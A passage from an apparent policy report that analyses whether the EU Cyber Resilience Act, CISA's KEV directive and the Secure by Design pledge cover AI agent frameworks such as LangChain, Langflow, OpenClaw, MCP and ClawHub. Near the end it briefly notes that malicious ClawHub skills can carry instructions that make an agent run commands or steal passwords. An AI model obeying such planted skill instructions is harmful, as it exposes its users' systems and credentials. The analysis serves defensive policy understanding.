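The line is harder to draw for a library such as LangChain, because its company gives it away but sells services alongside it. Under the recitals, a component that other manufacturers build into their products counts as on the market only if its original maker monetizes it. The industry group OSADL (2026) concludes that a component is probably commercial only if its maker also distributes it for a fee outside the public repository. Open Source For You summarizes the Commission's final guidance more broadly, as covering projects that monetize services through their software.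 The two readings could lead to different answers for a company like LangChain.

The OpenClaw Foundation, a nonprofit with sponsors that build products on OpenClaw, closely fits the description of a steward. The recitals treat nonprofit development as non-commercial if all earnings after costs serve nonprofit goals. If the foundation is a steward, it may keep the sandbox off by default after December 2027. A company that sells its own OpenClaw-based assistant in the EU would be a manufacturer and would have to justify copying that setting.

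The Act doesn't cover unpaid developers who publish a framework for free, or people who contribute code to somebody else's project. An individual can't be a steward. It is unclear whether the Act covers developers who receive substantial donations. Open Source For You reports that the guidance treats a donation as commercial if users effectively have to pay it to get the software or essential updates.

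The Act can still affect volunteers' code through the companies that use it. A manufacturer must check the free components it builds into a product. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the maintainers, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it writes for the component. Volunteers could receive more vulnerability reports as a result, but some will include a patch.

### What open-source developers objected to

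The Commission proposed the Act in September 2022. The draft already exempted non-commercial open-source software, but open-source organizations considered the boundary too vague. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that it could become liable for products that contained Python code, even though it had never earned anything from them. It was also concerned about PyPI, where it hosts other people's packages for free. The same month, the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source groups complained in an open letter that lawmakers had not adequately consulted the open-source community.

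The final text addresses much of this. Lawmakers created the steward category and exempted stewards from fines. They stated in the recitals that hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself put it on the market, and that how a project finances its development doesn't determine whether it is commercial.

Manufacturers also gained some flexibility. An earlier draft, reproduced in *Cyber Resilience Act Annex 1*, prohibited known exploitable vulnerabilities in every product. The adopted annex makes this requirement depend on the risk assessment, like the one on secure defaults, and adds the exception for tailor-made products.

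Lawmakers left the test for commercial activity mostly in the recitals, which carry less legal weight than the articles. The steward role was also new to the law. In *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, written for the Eclipse Foundation, Rybczynska (2025) noted that many questions remained about stewards' responsibilities. The compromise protects foundations from obligations they could not meet, but it also exempts a well-funded foundation behind an agent framework from the rule that would matter most to the framework's users.

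### What a KEV listing obliges agencies to do

CISA's directive BOD 22-01, issued in November 2021, binds US federal civilian agencies. When CISA adds a vulnerability to the KEV catalog, each agency must fix it by the deadline on its own systems and on systems that others run for it. The standard deadline is two weeks for vulnerabilities with a CVE from 2021 or later and six months for older ones, though CISA can set a different one. If an agency can't fix the flaw, it must take the affected software off its network.

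The directive does not cover military and intelligence systems, companies, or private users. CISA urges them to use the catalog to decide what to patch first. This is useful advice for an operator without security staff, because the catalog is far shorter than the list of all known vulnerabilities. However, some of Langflow's flaws were added to it late.

A catalog listing does not require the software's maker to act, although customers who must patch will press for a fix. A flaw is listed only after it has been attacked and has a CVE, so listings seldom cover insecure defaults directly. Langflow's automatic login could qualify because IBM gave it a CVE, but OpenClaw's default of running commands without approval is unlikely to get one.

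The European reporting duty requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities what it knows about a flaw, often before the public hears of it. After a fix is available, ENISA adds the flaw to a public European database in agreement with the manufacturer. An operator therefore can't rely on the EU system for a warning within 24 hours.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 for makers of business software. Signers promised to work toward seven goals and show measurable progress within a year. The goals include wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, and faster installation of patches by customers. The default-password goal covers mistakes like Langflow's fixed administrator password, but none of the seven directly covers a program that requires no password.

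The pledge is voluntary and has no legal force, and CISA can't penalize a company that misses a goal. It was not intended for individual developers with new agents. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, two officials who had led the initiative, left the agency in April 2025, and it is unclear how actively CISA still promotes the pledge in 2026.

### Would these rules have covered the first releases?

The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements didn't apply to any of the five first releases because they all came out before December 2027. The table shows the likely result if the Act had been in full effect.

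| First release | Likely position under the Act | Secure default required? |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, 2023 | Depends on whether its owner monetized it | Only if it did |
| LangChain, with early code-running features | Free component from a company | Only if the company monetized it |
| MCP, November 2024 | A written standard, not a software product | Not for the standard; yes for commercial clients |
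| OpenClaw, November 2025 | An individual's free project | Probably not |
| ClawHub, by January 2026 | A host for other people's files | Probably not |

MCP is the case where the Act could require more than the project does. A company that sells an MCP client would have to make its product secure, even though the protocol leaves authorization optional. The Act would apply to fewer servers, because many remote ones are online services, not products that customers install. It covers a service only if a product needs it to work and the product's maker is responsible for it.

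Another gap is that the Act may not cover most ClawHub skills, because it defines software as computer code and only about a tenth of the skills had code files in May. It is unclear whether a page of instructions that makes an agent run commands counts as software. Even if it does, a criminal who publishes password-stealing skills won't follow the Act, and the host has no general duty to scan them.

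The Act lets a manufacturer release unfinished software that doesn't comply, such as a beta version, if the manufacturer marks it clearly and offers it only for a limited testing period. The recitals still call for a risk assessment and as much security as possible. An agent framework that stayed in beta for years while companies used it would not qualify.

The Act also does little for copies already running, since a server that nobody updates will keep its old default. Products that reached the market before December 11, 2027 fall under the security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A feature update that adds new risks can count as a substantial modification, while an update that only fixes security usually doesn't. Frameworks that add features every few weeks will therefore probably come under the rules soon after the deadline, if their makers count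 as manufacturers under the Act.
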